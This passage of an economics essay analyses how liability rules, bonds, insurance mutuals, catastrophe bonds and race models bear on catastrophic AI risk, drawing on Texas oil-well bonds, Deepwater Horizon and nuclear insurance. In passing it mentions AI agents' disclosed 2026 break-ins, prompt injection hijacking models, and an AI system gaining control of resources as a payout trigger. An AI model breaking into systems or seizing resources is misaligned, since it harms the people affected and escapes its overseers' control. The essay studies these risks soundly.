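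From March 2002 the state required all producers to post a bond. Most bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the firm left pollution behind and couldn't pay for it. A firm with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, and one with a hundred or more needed a $250,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but sometimes charged firms with weak finances or bad safety records more than 10%. A safe firm with ten wells would pay a few hundred dollars a year, while a risky one might pay $2,500 or more and have to put up collateral.

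Each producer had to comply when its annual licence next came up for renewal. The renewal date depended on when the producer had first applied, so the order in which firms had to comply was close to random. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this timing to separate the effect of the bonds from changes in oil prices and everything else that affected all firms at once.

| | Firms leaving, year before | Firms leaving, year of the change |
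|---|---|---|
| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the overall exit rate fell to 5.5% the year after the change. Small firms that stayed cut their production by about 5%, and larger companies with better records took over most of the output of the firms that left.

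Environmental outcomes also improved. The number of abandoned wells per lease fell by 65%, violations of water protection rules by about a quarter, and blowouts per active drilling rig by 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. The theory predicts this, since large drillers already had enough to lose.

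The evidence on accidents is weaker than the evidence on exits, because accidents are rare and Boomhower had to compare several years before the change with several years after it. Comparing Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change, reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%. Much of the improvement seems to have come from firms that stayed, so the bonds did more than remove the worst operators. In the 2015 version of the paper, violations fell by 16% among the firms that stayed and by 19% across the industry.

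Even so, the bonds didn't always cover the full cost of plugging wells. At the state's estimate of $2 per foot, plugging a hundred wells of average depth would cost $660,000, but a firm with that many wells could post a $250,000 bond. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, as companies sold old wells to smaller and smaller firms.

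### Limits on damages set by law

A legal cap on damages limits what a firm pays, just as a lack of assets does, even if the firm could pay in full. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes companies that drill off the American coast pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill. But it originally capped their liability for other damage, such as lost income from fishing and tourism, at $75 million. If a spill did $10 billion of such damage, the driller would pay less than 1% of it under that cap.

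In April 2010 an explosion killed 11 workers and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP waived the cap, and by 2018 it put the total cost at about $65 billion. That includes clean-up and penalties, which the cap never covered, but also billions paid to people and businesses for losses that it did cover. Transocean, which owned the rig, instead asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 shipping law.

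BP's payment doesn't show that caps are harmless. The cap doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and a judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014, so it would probably have lost the protection anyway. The government also had a great deal of leverage over BP, which wanted to keep drilling in American waters. And BP was rich enough to pay, whereas a driller with $2 billion in assets could have covered about 3% of the bill.

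The exceptions give a driller a strong reason to obey federal safety rules but little reason to do more than they require. A firm that meets the conditions stops paying for the remaining risk, as under the Illinois bill to protect AI developers who publish safety plans. After the spill, senators proposed raising the cap to $10 billion, but Congress didn't, and inflation adjustments had brought it to only about $168 million by 2023.

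### Would shared liability make AI developers watch each other?

Shavell discussed several remedies for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, and each has a drawback. Requiring a minimum level of assets shuts out firms that could easily pay for the average harm they do. If a chemical plant might do several million dollars of harm, but only $100,000 on average, a firm willing to pay the $100,000 should be allowed to run it. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would stop many such firms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the same objection to insurance requirements, which the next section covers. Safety regulation makes firms take care, but they still have too much reason to take up risky activities. Prison deters people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive.

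The law can also make someone else pay, such as a parent company. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets and can control what the dangerous firm does.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should together pay the rest, with riskier firms paying more. He bases the proposal on the American system of state insurance guaranty associations, which pay claims when an insurer fails.

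Suppose there are five developers with $2 billion each, and one does $10 billion of harm. It loses everything, the other four pay $2 billion each, and the victims receive the full $10 billion. But the firm that caused the harm still loses only its own $2 billion, so it has no more reason to be careful than before, and it spends $69 million and leaves a 5% risk. Any improvement in safety has to come from the other four.

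The four companies have a motive to pay for more care, because together they stand to lose $8 billion. Raising the firm's spending on care to $230 million would cost an extra $161 million and cut the risk by four percentage points. That would save the four companies $320 million on average, so they could pay for all of the extra care and still gain. This is the kind of bargain Coase had in mind, and four companies can negotiate it far more easily than millions of potential victims can.

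But a single rival wouldn't pay for extra care alone. With $2 billion at stake, it would save only one dollar from the first extra dollar it spent, and less from each dollar after that. The four rivals would have to act together, although each would prefer the others to pay.

Friedman expects developers to find a way to manage their shared liability. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account of the idea, he suggests that they might insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do, or agree to develop and share safety tools. Shared tools are the most convincing possibility. A developer that pays for safety research normally wouldn't want its rivals to copy the results, but under shared liability it would, because their accidents would cost it money.

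Developers would find it harder to monitor each other. They understand the technology better than regulators do, but they would need to see the models, test results and security arrangements that companies most want to hide from competitors. American utilities inspected one another after Three Mile Island, but most of them sold electricity in separate territories and didn't compete for customers. Developers would also need some power to stop a careless rival from releasing a model, since they have, in Shavell's terms, assets but little control.

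Another problem is that the proposed formula for dividing the bill depends on how big a developer is, not how careful it is. Friedman suggests basing each firm's share on things like its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. A firm that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same as before, though it would owe less if it trained smaller models. The formula might usefully discourage some risky activity, but it wouldn't reward care unless it also used something like the results of outside audits.

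Moral hazard is also a danger, because a firm may take less care when others cover its losses. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money. But he worries that this could bankrupt a developer close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology, so he considers having rivals pay earlier. In the example, if rivals took over payment after the first $1 billion, the responsible firm's share would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and it would spend nothing on care. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan, which would restore some of the incentive to take care if the firm survived to repay it.

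On these numbers, shared liability would mostly spread the cost of an accident among developers, which would still help the victims. It would make developers safer mainly if they also set up an inspectorate with real powers, though it would give them a reason to want one. Shared liability also depends on courts holding the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The firms' combined assets limit what they can pay. Five firms with $2 billion each could pay for a $10 billion accident, but for only 1% of a $1 trillion one.

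### Charging small accidents for large risks

After a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, there might be no court to sue in and no company to pay. Weil therefore proposes that courts act when a developer's conduct causes a smaller accident, one the developer can afford to pay for. On top of compensation for the victims, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

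Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same conduct also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay an extra $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never happens.

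Suppose $20 million of better testing would halve the chances of both the small accident and the catastrophe. The testing would save the developer $50 million in expected awards, which equals the expected harm it prevents.

The method works only if the developer can pay the larger award. A firm with $2 billion would go bankrupt, so its expected payment would be only $20 million, a fifth of the $100 million it should be. That firm would pay in full only if the small accident happened at least 5% of the time, because the award would then be $2 billion or less. If the accident happened only once in 10,000 times, the award would need to be $1 trillion.

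A developer might also reduce the risk of small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose it spends $5 million on a filter that halves the chance of the accident it can pay for but does nothing about the catastrophe. If the award stays at $10 billion, the developer saves $50 million in expected payments, while the expected harm to everyone else is still $100 million. To make the expected payments match that harm again, the court would have to recognize that the filter reduced only the smaller risk and raise the award to $20 billion.

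Weil's answer is for courts to add punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one. A developer would then gain less by removing harmless warning signs. This seems right in principle, but courts would have to make another difficult estimate, about a technology that engineers don't fully understand.

Developers could also hide small accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed their agents' 2026 break-ins, and the public learned a good deal from the disclosures. If each disclosure could have led to a multibillion-dollar award, the firms' lawyers would have had much more reason to advise silence. A rule that multiplied awards for concealed accidents would help, but only when someone discovered them.

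American law doesn't allow awards of this kind. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a harm that never happened. He thinks courts could change both rules but legislatures are more likely to, and that a statute would warn developers in advance. Even with a statute, the awards might be unconstitutional. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation would be acceptable. If the small accident did $50 million of harm, a $10 billion award would be 200 times as large.

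A jury would also need to know the odds of the catastrophe, which experts dispute, and the odds that the same conduct would cause a small accident. It would estimate both just after an accident, when the danger looks most obvious. If one expert witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the right award is $10 billion by the first estimate and $1 trillion by the second, and the accident gives the jury almost no way to tell which witness is closer.

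## Can insurance put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

Texas's bonds worked partly because insurers charged risky drillers more than safe ones. Such premiums give even a firm that could never pay the damages a reason to reduce the risk. But insurance also creates moral hazard, since someone else pays for the accident. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the insurer can see of what the firm does.

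### What a premium does to care

Suppose the law makes the firm from the previous section, which has $2 billion in assets and could do $10 billion of harm, insure against the whole $10 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects. If the insurer can measure the firm's care and cuts the premium as the risk falls, the firm saves a dollar for every dollar of expected harm it prevents. It spends $230 million on care, leaves a 1% risk and pays a premium of $100 million. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same, so the firm can't lower its premium by taking care and spends nothing on it.

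| Insurance | Care the firm buys | Remaining risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $69 million | 5% | $500 million |
| Full cover, premium ignores care | $0 | 10% | $1 billion |
| Full cover, premium reflects a fifth of any change in risk | $69 million | 5% | $500 million |
| Full cover, premium reflects half of any change | $161 million | 2% | $200 million |
| Full cover, premium reflects all of any change | $230 million | 1% | $100 million |

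Without insurance, the firm already bears a fifth of the harm, because it can lose its $2 billion. Full cover therefore makes it safer only if the premium reflects more than a fifth of any change in risk. If the premium reflects less, moral hazard makes the firm less safe than it would be without insurance.

Insurers can limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of a loss that the firm must pay before the insurer pays the rest. If the firm had to pay the first $2 billion and the insurer the other $8 billion, the owners would lose as much in an accident as they do now. The firm would still spend $69 million on care even if the premium ignored care, and it would spend $179 million if the premium reflected half of any change in risk. It is therefore much less risky to make firms insure losses they can't pay than to let them insure losses they could pay themselves.

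Few firms in this position would choose to buy such cover. Without insurance, the firm expects to spend $169 million on precautions and damages. With full, accurately priced cover, it would spend $330 million, and most of the extra $161 million would protect people it could never have compensated.

Insurance is also limited by weaknesses in liability law, because an insurer pays only what the firm owes. If victims collect only a fifth of the time, a fair premium for a 1% chance of $10 billion of harm is $20 million instead of $100 million. Even if insurers priced the risk perfectly, the firm would then act as if it bore only a fifth of the harm.

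### How insurers make customers safer

Insurers have tools besides price. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, when the city's wooden houses often burned down. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. Modern insurers also inspect, refuse cover to firms that won't adopt basic precautions, and reject claims from customers who broke the terms. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer once monitoring started.

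Insurers' safety efforts can also protect outsiders, as they do with cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against harm to others. Because insurers pay those claims, they fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Few car buyers would pay for that rating themselves.

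In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if something has already distorted a firm's incentives and the insurer can see and influence what the firm does. He found several such distortions in frontier AI, including the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy and a reputation that the whole industry shares, all described in earlier sections. He also identified overconfident founders, and managers who expect to have left before a rare accident happens.

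The framework favours insurance against large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders, and the pollution insurance studies Trout cites fit this pattern. Cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it.

Trout did not think the richest developers were judgment-proof, at least for claims of up to $20 billion. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was writing before investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. This makes the case for insuring the largest developers weaker than the table suggests. If a developer can pay for an accident and expects courts to make it pay, an insurer helps only if it judges the risk more realistically than the developer does or funds precautions that no single developer would fund.

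Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He did this research before joining, and the company didn't pay for it, but his conclusions suit an AI insurer's business interests.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a natural comparison because it also covers a fast-changing technology and has a record going back years. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) uses that record to argue that insurers will struggle to tell one AI developer's risk from another's. According to Trout's account of their argument, cyber insurers set prices mainly by easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore see little change in its premium.

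Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the overall risk fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of the premiums they collected, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, and then fell back. Both sides can be right, because an insurer can make money by charging the right price on average while giving no individual customer a reason to be safer (the second row of the table).

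Crude pricing still affects how much risky activity a firm takes on. If a developer pays a premium for each model it releases, it may drop the least valuable releases. Insurers can also set conditions without measuring anyone's risk precisely. Some cyber insurers require customers to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model.

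Liability insurers profit from lower payouts, and preventing harm is only one way to lower them. Schwarcz and Wolff, with Daniel Woods, argued in 2022 that lawyers often control the investigation of a cyberattack so that its findings stay confidential. This helps the company in court but makes it harder to learn what went wrong. An AI insurer would have the same incentive to keep findings confidential, especially under a negligence rule, where who pays depends on evidence of carelessness.

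Competition between insurers can also weaken their efforts to make customers safer. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz pointed out that if one insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium. Insurers chasing market share may also charge too little for the risk. Trout agrees, which is partly why he wants a single specialist insurer for frontier AI. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses, so they and Trout disagree mainly about how common effective insurers are.

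### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI accidents because nothing in them excluded AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" to the hacking losses that insurers covered twenty years ago without having charged for them. Insurers particularly fear many identical claims at once. In one of Lyons's examples, a badly adjusted AI inspection system passes thousands of defective products in a single run.

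In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard wording for American liability policies, released optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reported that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these clauses or their own versions by April. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, added that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

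The exclusions have reached professional policies too. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers in November that most of their clients hadn't checked their policies. But plenty of cover remains. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that a think tank had found most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. That leaves customers and insurers to argue over cover after an accident, and American courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said blanket exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

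New insurance clauses that exclude AI accidents change little for the largest disasters. Trout wrote in 2025 that existing policies almost certainly already excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limited what they paid for any single claim. The clauses matter more to businesses that use AI. A contractor that has to pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to check the software's work, and may demand a safer product from the developer. But if the contractor has $500,000 in assets and an AI-written safety plan leads to a $5 million injury, the victim may collect only a tenth of the damages.

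In January, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, described how specialist insurers and start-ups have begun to fill the gap. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed four government measures to build a stronger market. Allen mainly wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI instead of slowing it. That would help a hospital that hesitates to buy an AI system because it fears being sued, but it would do much less for the victims of a pandemic, who need an insurer to cover the developer's liability.

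### How nuclear power insures itself

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when American utilities mostly refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry cover, capped what they could owe and put the government behind losses above that. The industry has since taken over most of the government's part. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the total now available at more than $16 billion. It comes in layers:

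| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for each reactor site | Insurers, from yearly premiums | $500 million |
| Charges after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% if that runs out | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

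Reactor owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens. They then pay an equal amount for each large reactor, whoever was at fault (Congressional Research Service, 2025). After a $10 billion accident, private insurance would pay $500 million and the owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company with one reactor would therefore pay 1% of the harm it had caused, so this layer gives it almost no reason to be careful. The other owners, who would pay nearly all the rest, have a strong reason to watch it. Trout adds that the law does not charge more for riskier reactors.

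Much of the pressure for safety at nuclear plants comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies with a monopoly on the first layer of liability coverage. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds surcharges for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with the government's safety reports.

The utilities also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, meaning its customers own it. It pays for damage to their own plants and for replacement electricity while a reactor is shut. Members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. The teams grade each plant in private, and a poor grade can raise the plant's premium and embarrass its chief executive in front of peers.

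Although the mutual covers only the owners' losses, it probably protects the neighbours too, because a meltdown that endangered them would also destroy an expensive reactor. AI doesn't always work this way. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon does no damage to the company that trained it, so an AI mutual would need to cover harm to outsiders directly.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the odds well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's 1975 estimate was once every 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But premiums also include a margin for uncertainty and profit, so the insurers may have believed the odds were lower than their prices implied.

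### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout's 2025 article proposes something similar for AI. The law would require the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each for specified catastrophes, and the policies couldn't exclude weapons of mass destruction or attacks on infrastructure. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, but would probably refuse much beyond $500 million. He would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they didn't, the government would threaten to make insurance companies form a pool, which would charge developers more.

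In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026), with Trout and Rune Kvist, argues that because the developers' own money would be at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Lawsuits, by contrast, rarely lead to an expert investigation of what went wrong. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the company that Trout works for, so all three have an interest in AI insurance.

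Pooled research is probably the strongest part of the proposal. In an earlier example, three firms each declined to pay 1,000 for research that would have saved each firm 600. A mutual that paid all three firms' claims would save 1,800 from the same research, so it would do the research and share the results with every member.

The mutual would have trouble spreading the risk. A car insurer with a million customers can predict its yearly claims closely, but this mutual might have only five members. If each member took the efficient amount of care and ran one project a year with a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, together they would pay $500 million a year in premiums, and one accident would use up twenty years' worth. In most years the fund would grow, but an accident in the third year would leave it about $8.5 billion short. The mutual would need outside investors, help from the government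 or the right to bill members afterwards, as the nuclear pool does.

Members of a mutual might also agree on standards that suit themselves. Trout warns that under negligence, a liability insurer with no competitors may prefer low industry standards, because courts use those standards to decide who was careless. Developers who own their insurer would have even more reason to keep them low. Strict liability would remove this motive, because the mutual would then pay for every accident that victims could prove, even if the developer had met the standards.

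*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a structure closer to the Price-Anderson Act, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and government cover for rare catastrophes. The government cover would help victims, but it would not encourage developers to take more care unless they paid for it according to their risk.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money into a separate fund, which holds it in safe assets, and they receive interest until a defined disaster occurs. If one does, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the fund already holds the money, victims' compensation doesn't depend on whether anyone is still solvent.

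AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies catastrophe bonds to AI. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that because nobody knows the true odds. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bonds' value each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million, at most a twentieth of the cost of a $10 billion accident. If the law required developers to take part and investors became more confident, the total might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within a few years.

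Each developer's rate would depend partly on an independent safety index, so safer companies would pay less. But a developer paying $10 million a year can't save more than that by becoming safer, which is little compared with the hundreds of millions that AI Frontiers says developers already spend on safety and compliance. The bonds would have to be far larger for the discount to matter much, though the index's audits might be useful anyway.

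Deciding when the bonds should pay out is also difficult. If investors lose their money only once a court has awarded damages, victims could wait for years. Payment would be faster if it were tied to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, but that event might cause no harm, or a disaster might happen without it. Paying when losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but also makes careful developers help pay for the harm careless ones cause.

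AI Frontiers suggests that failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might be, but investors could also stay away because they found the terms confusing or because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time. For the same reasons, the price would be a poor measure of the odds of a disaster. On these assumptions, at least four-fifths of the interest pays investors for accepting uncertainty, and the rest covers expected losses.

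### Disasters too large to insure

The largest insurance policies for companies such as airlines and nuclear operators cover a few billion dollars each. Trout estimates that a company can get at most about $20 billion of coverage by combining policies. The capital behind all American property and liability insurance totaled about $1.1 trillion in 2023, and it also has to back the country's home, car and business policies. A disaster that did $1 trillion of harm would use up nearly all of that capital. Insurers rely on their customers' losses coming at different times, but a pandemic or a nationwide blackout would hit many customers at once. Insurance also can't compensate anyone for a disaster that kills everyone.

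Insurance might still reduce the chance of such a disaster if the precautions against it also prevented smaller accidents. But an insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether the harm is $2 billion or $2 trillion. Like the judgment-proof firm, it has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that only makes the worst accidents less severe.

Even when its payout is capped, an insurer needs to estimate the odds of a loss. Trout finds that insurers do this reasonably well for rare dangers they have recognized, such as reactor accidents, and badly for those they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

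Insurers now recognize AI catastrophe as a danger. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would show insurers how much a given disaster could cost them, but it would help less with estimating how likely the disaster is, because each scenario assumes that it happens.

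Even if an insurer only rewards developers for being safer than their rivals, it has to estimate how likely an accident is, because the right discount depends on that probability. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a $10 billion accident. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the insurer should cut the premium by $5 million. If it is 1 in 10,000, the discount should be $500,000, and a precaution costing $2 million isn't worth taking. A government that charged developers for the losses no insurer will cover, as Trout has also suggested, would need the same estimate.

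## Do developers weigh the risk because they would suffer it too?

Courts and insurers can do little about a disaster that kills everyone, but AI developers and their families would die in it too, and their shareholders would lose everything. An oil driller can live far from the river he pollutes, whereas nobody at an AI company could live out of reach of a global catastrophe. On this view, developers have more reason to avoid the worst risk than any other. If they run it anyway, they must be misjudging it, and better research would help more than making them pay.

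### The staff's share of the loss

Developers would bear only a very small share of the harm. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the usual $10 million per statistical life to price a 1% risk of death from AI at $100,000 a person. That comes to $500 million for a developer's 5,000 staff and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans, so the staff bear about 0.0015% of the American loss and a smaller share of the world's. A 1% chance of wiping out a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in November, costs its shareholders another $15 billion, which raises the share of the American loss to about 0.05%.

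However, a tiny share of an enormous loss can still be a lot of money. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed every American would do $3.4 quadrillion of harm. The table uses that figure in the first section's formula, where a developer starts with a 10% risk and each $69 million spent on care halves that risk.

| Whose losses the developer counts | Loss it counts | Care it buys | Remaining risk | Expected harm to Americans |
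|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its 5,000 staff | $50 billion | $391 million | 1 in 500 | $6.8 trillion |
| Its staff and shareholders | $1.55 trillion | $735 million | 1 in 15,500 | $220 billion |
| All Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | $1.5 billion | 1 in 34 million | $100 million |

The objection therefore has some force. A developer that cared only about its own staff would spend more on preventing this disaster than it would on a $10 billion accident for which it had to pay in full. But it would stop at a 1 in 500 chance of killing everyone, when another $1.1 billion would almost remove the risk. (Nobody knows whether real safety spending would keep working that well at such low risks.)

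Jones supposes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction and that spending could remove at most half of it. He calculates that Americans should then spend about 16% of GDP a year for a decade on reducing the risk, even if they care nothing about future generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of GDP and tiny compared with the industry's research budget. A shortage of promising projects may explain some of that gap, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of death already makes developers careful enough.

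### When the danger cancels out

The table assumes that one developer controls the risk, but in a race, a developer may expect the disaster to be about as likely whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies this case with two rival states, each deciding whether to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can.

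Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deploying it costs 10. Deployment has a 10% chance of going wrong and doing the same damage, D, to both states. The leader expects to get 0.9 × 100 − 10 − 0.1 × D, and the follower expects −0.1 × D.

| Damage to each side (D) | Leader expects | Follower expects | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
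| 1,000 | −20 | −100 | 80 |
| 10,000 | −920 | −1,000 | 80 |

The damage appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. With V for the prize, I for the cost of deploying, π for the chance that all goes well and S for the follower's share of the prize, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

and leading pays whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't contain D. At a damage of 1,000, a state would race for any prize above about 11, although deployment is worth its expected cost only if the prize is above 122. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because a larger disaster makes deployment a worse bargain without making either side any less willing to race. Nuclear deterrence works differently, since a country that doesn't strike first can expect to go on living in peace.

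A penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. Tan suggests that a developer should post money before deployment and lose it if the system hasn't passed an independent safety check. In the example, losing anything over 80 would make an unchecked release unprofitable. Tan's equations instead multiply the penalty by the chance of disaster, so it would have to exceed 800. To make the leader count the harm to both sides, the penalty would have to be 2D, or 2,000 here. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage some releases.

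Sharing the prize would also help. If the follower were guaranteed more than about 44% of it, leading would no longer be worthwhile.

### Can one developer lower the risk by holding back?

Tan's result depends above all on the assumption that the follower can't lower the total risk by holding back, because the rival deploys anyway, just as soon and with the same odds of disaster. If holding back did remove some of the risk, the follower would have to weigh part of the damage. The worse the disaster, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to make a developer hold back. In the example, a developer facing damage of 1,000 would hold back if doing so removed more than 80% of the risk. With damage of 10,000, removing 8% would be enough.

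A leading developer probably has at least some influence over the risk. If it slows down, there is one fewer source of accidents, and its rivals face less pressure and have fewer new ideas to copy. A company far behind the leaders can change much less. The complete cancellation in Tan's model therefore looks too strong for the leading companies, though partial cancellation is plausible.

Tan's other assumptions also make the race look fiercer than the one between companies. The players are states that expect the loser to get almost nothing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both have large businesses and would probably keep them if the other pulled ahead. Even for states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Tan notes that the damage still cancels out if more players join, as long as it would hit them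 all equally.

### Believing that rivals are worse

Developers may also sincerely believe the risk is lower than others think. A company that puts the odds at a hundredth of the true figure will act as if it bore 1% of the harm, even if it bears all of it. Better knowledge would help here, so the objection is correct on that point. A charge based on someone else's estimate of the odds could also help, if that estimate were more accurate than the company's.

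Other developers may think the risk is high but expect their rivals to handle it worse. Suppose a state in Tan's example puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it leads and 20% if its rival does. With damage of 1,000, its gain from leading rises from 80 to 180, and with damage of 10,000 it rises to 1,080, so fear of disaster now speeds up the race. Both sides can hold this belief about each other, although at most one of them can be right. Tan interprets public remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as expressing this belief, and warns that a small disaster could make developers like these hurry more.

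### When fear supports an agreement

In their RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how shared danger can prevent a race. In their model, two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear an extra cost. Suppose the first to reach AGI gets 100 and the second gets 20, and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then raises its expected payoff by 24, before the shared cost. If that cost is below 24, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 24, neither country has a reason to accelerate as long as it trusts the other to stay careful.

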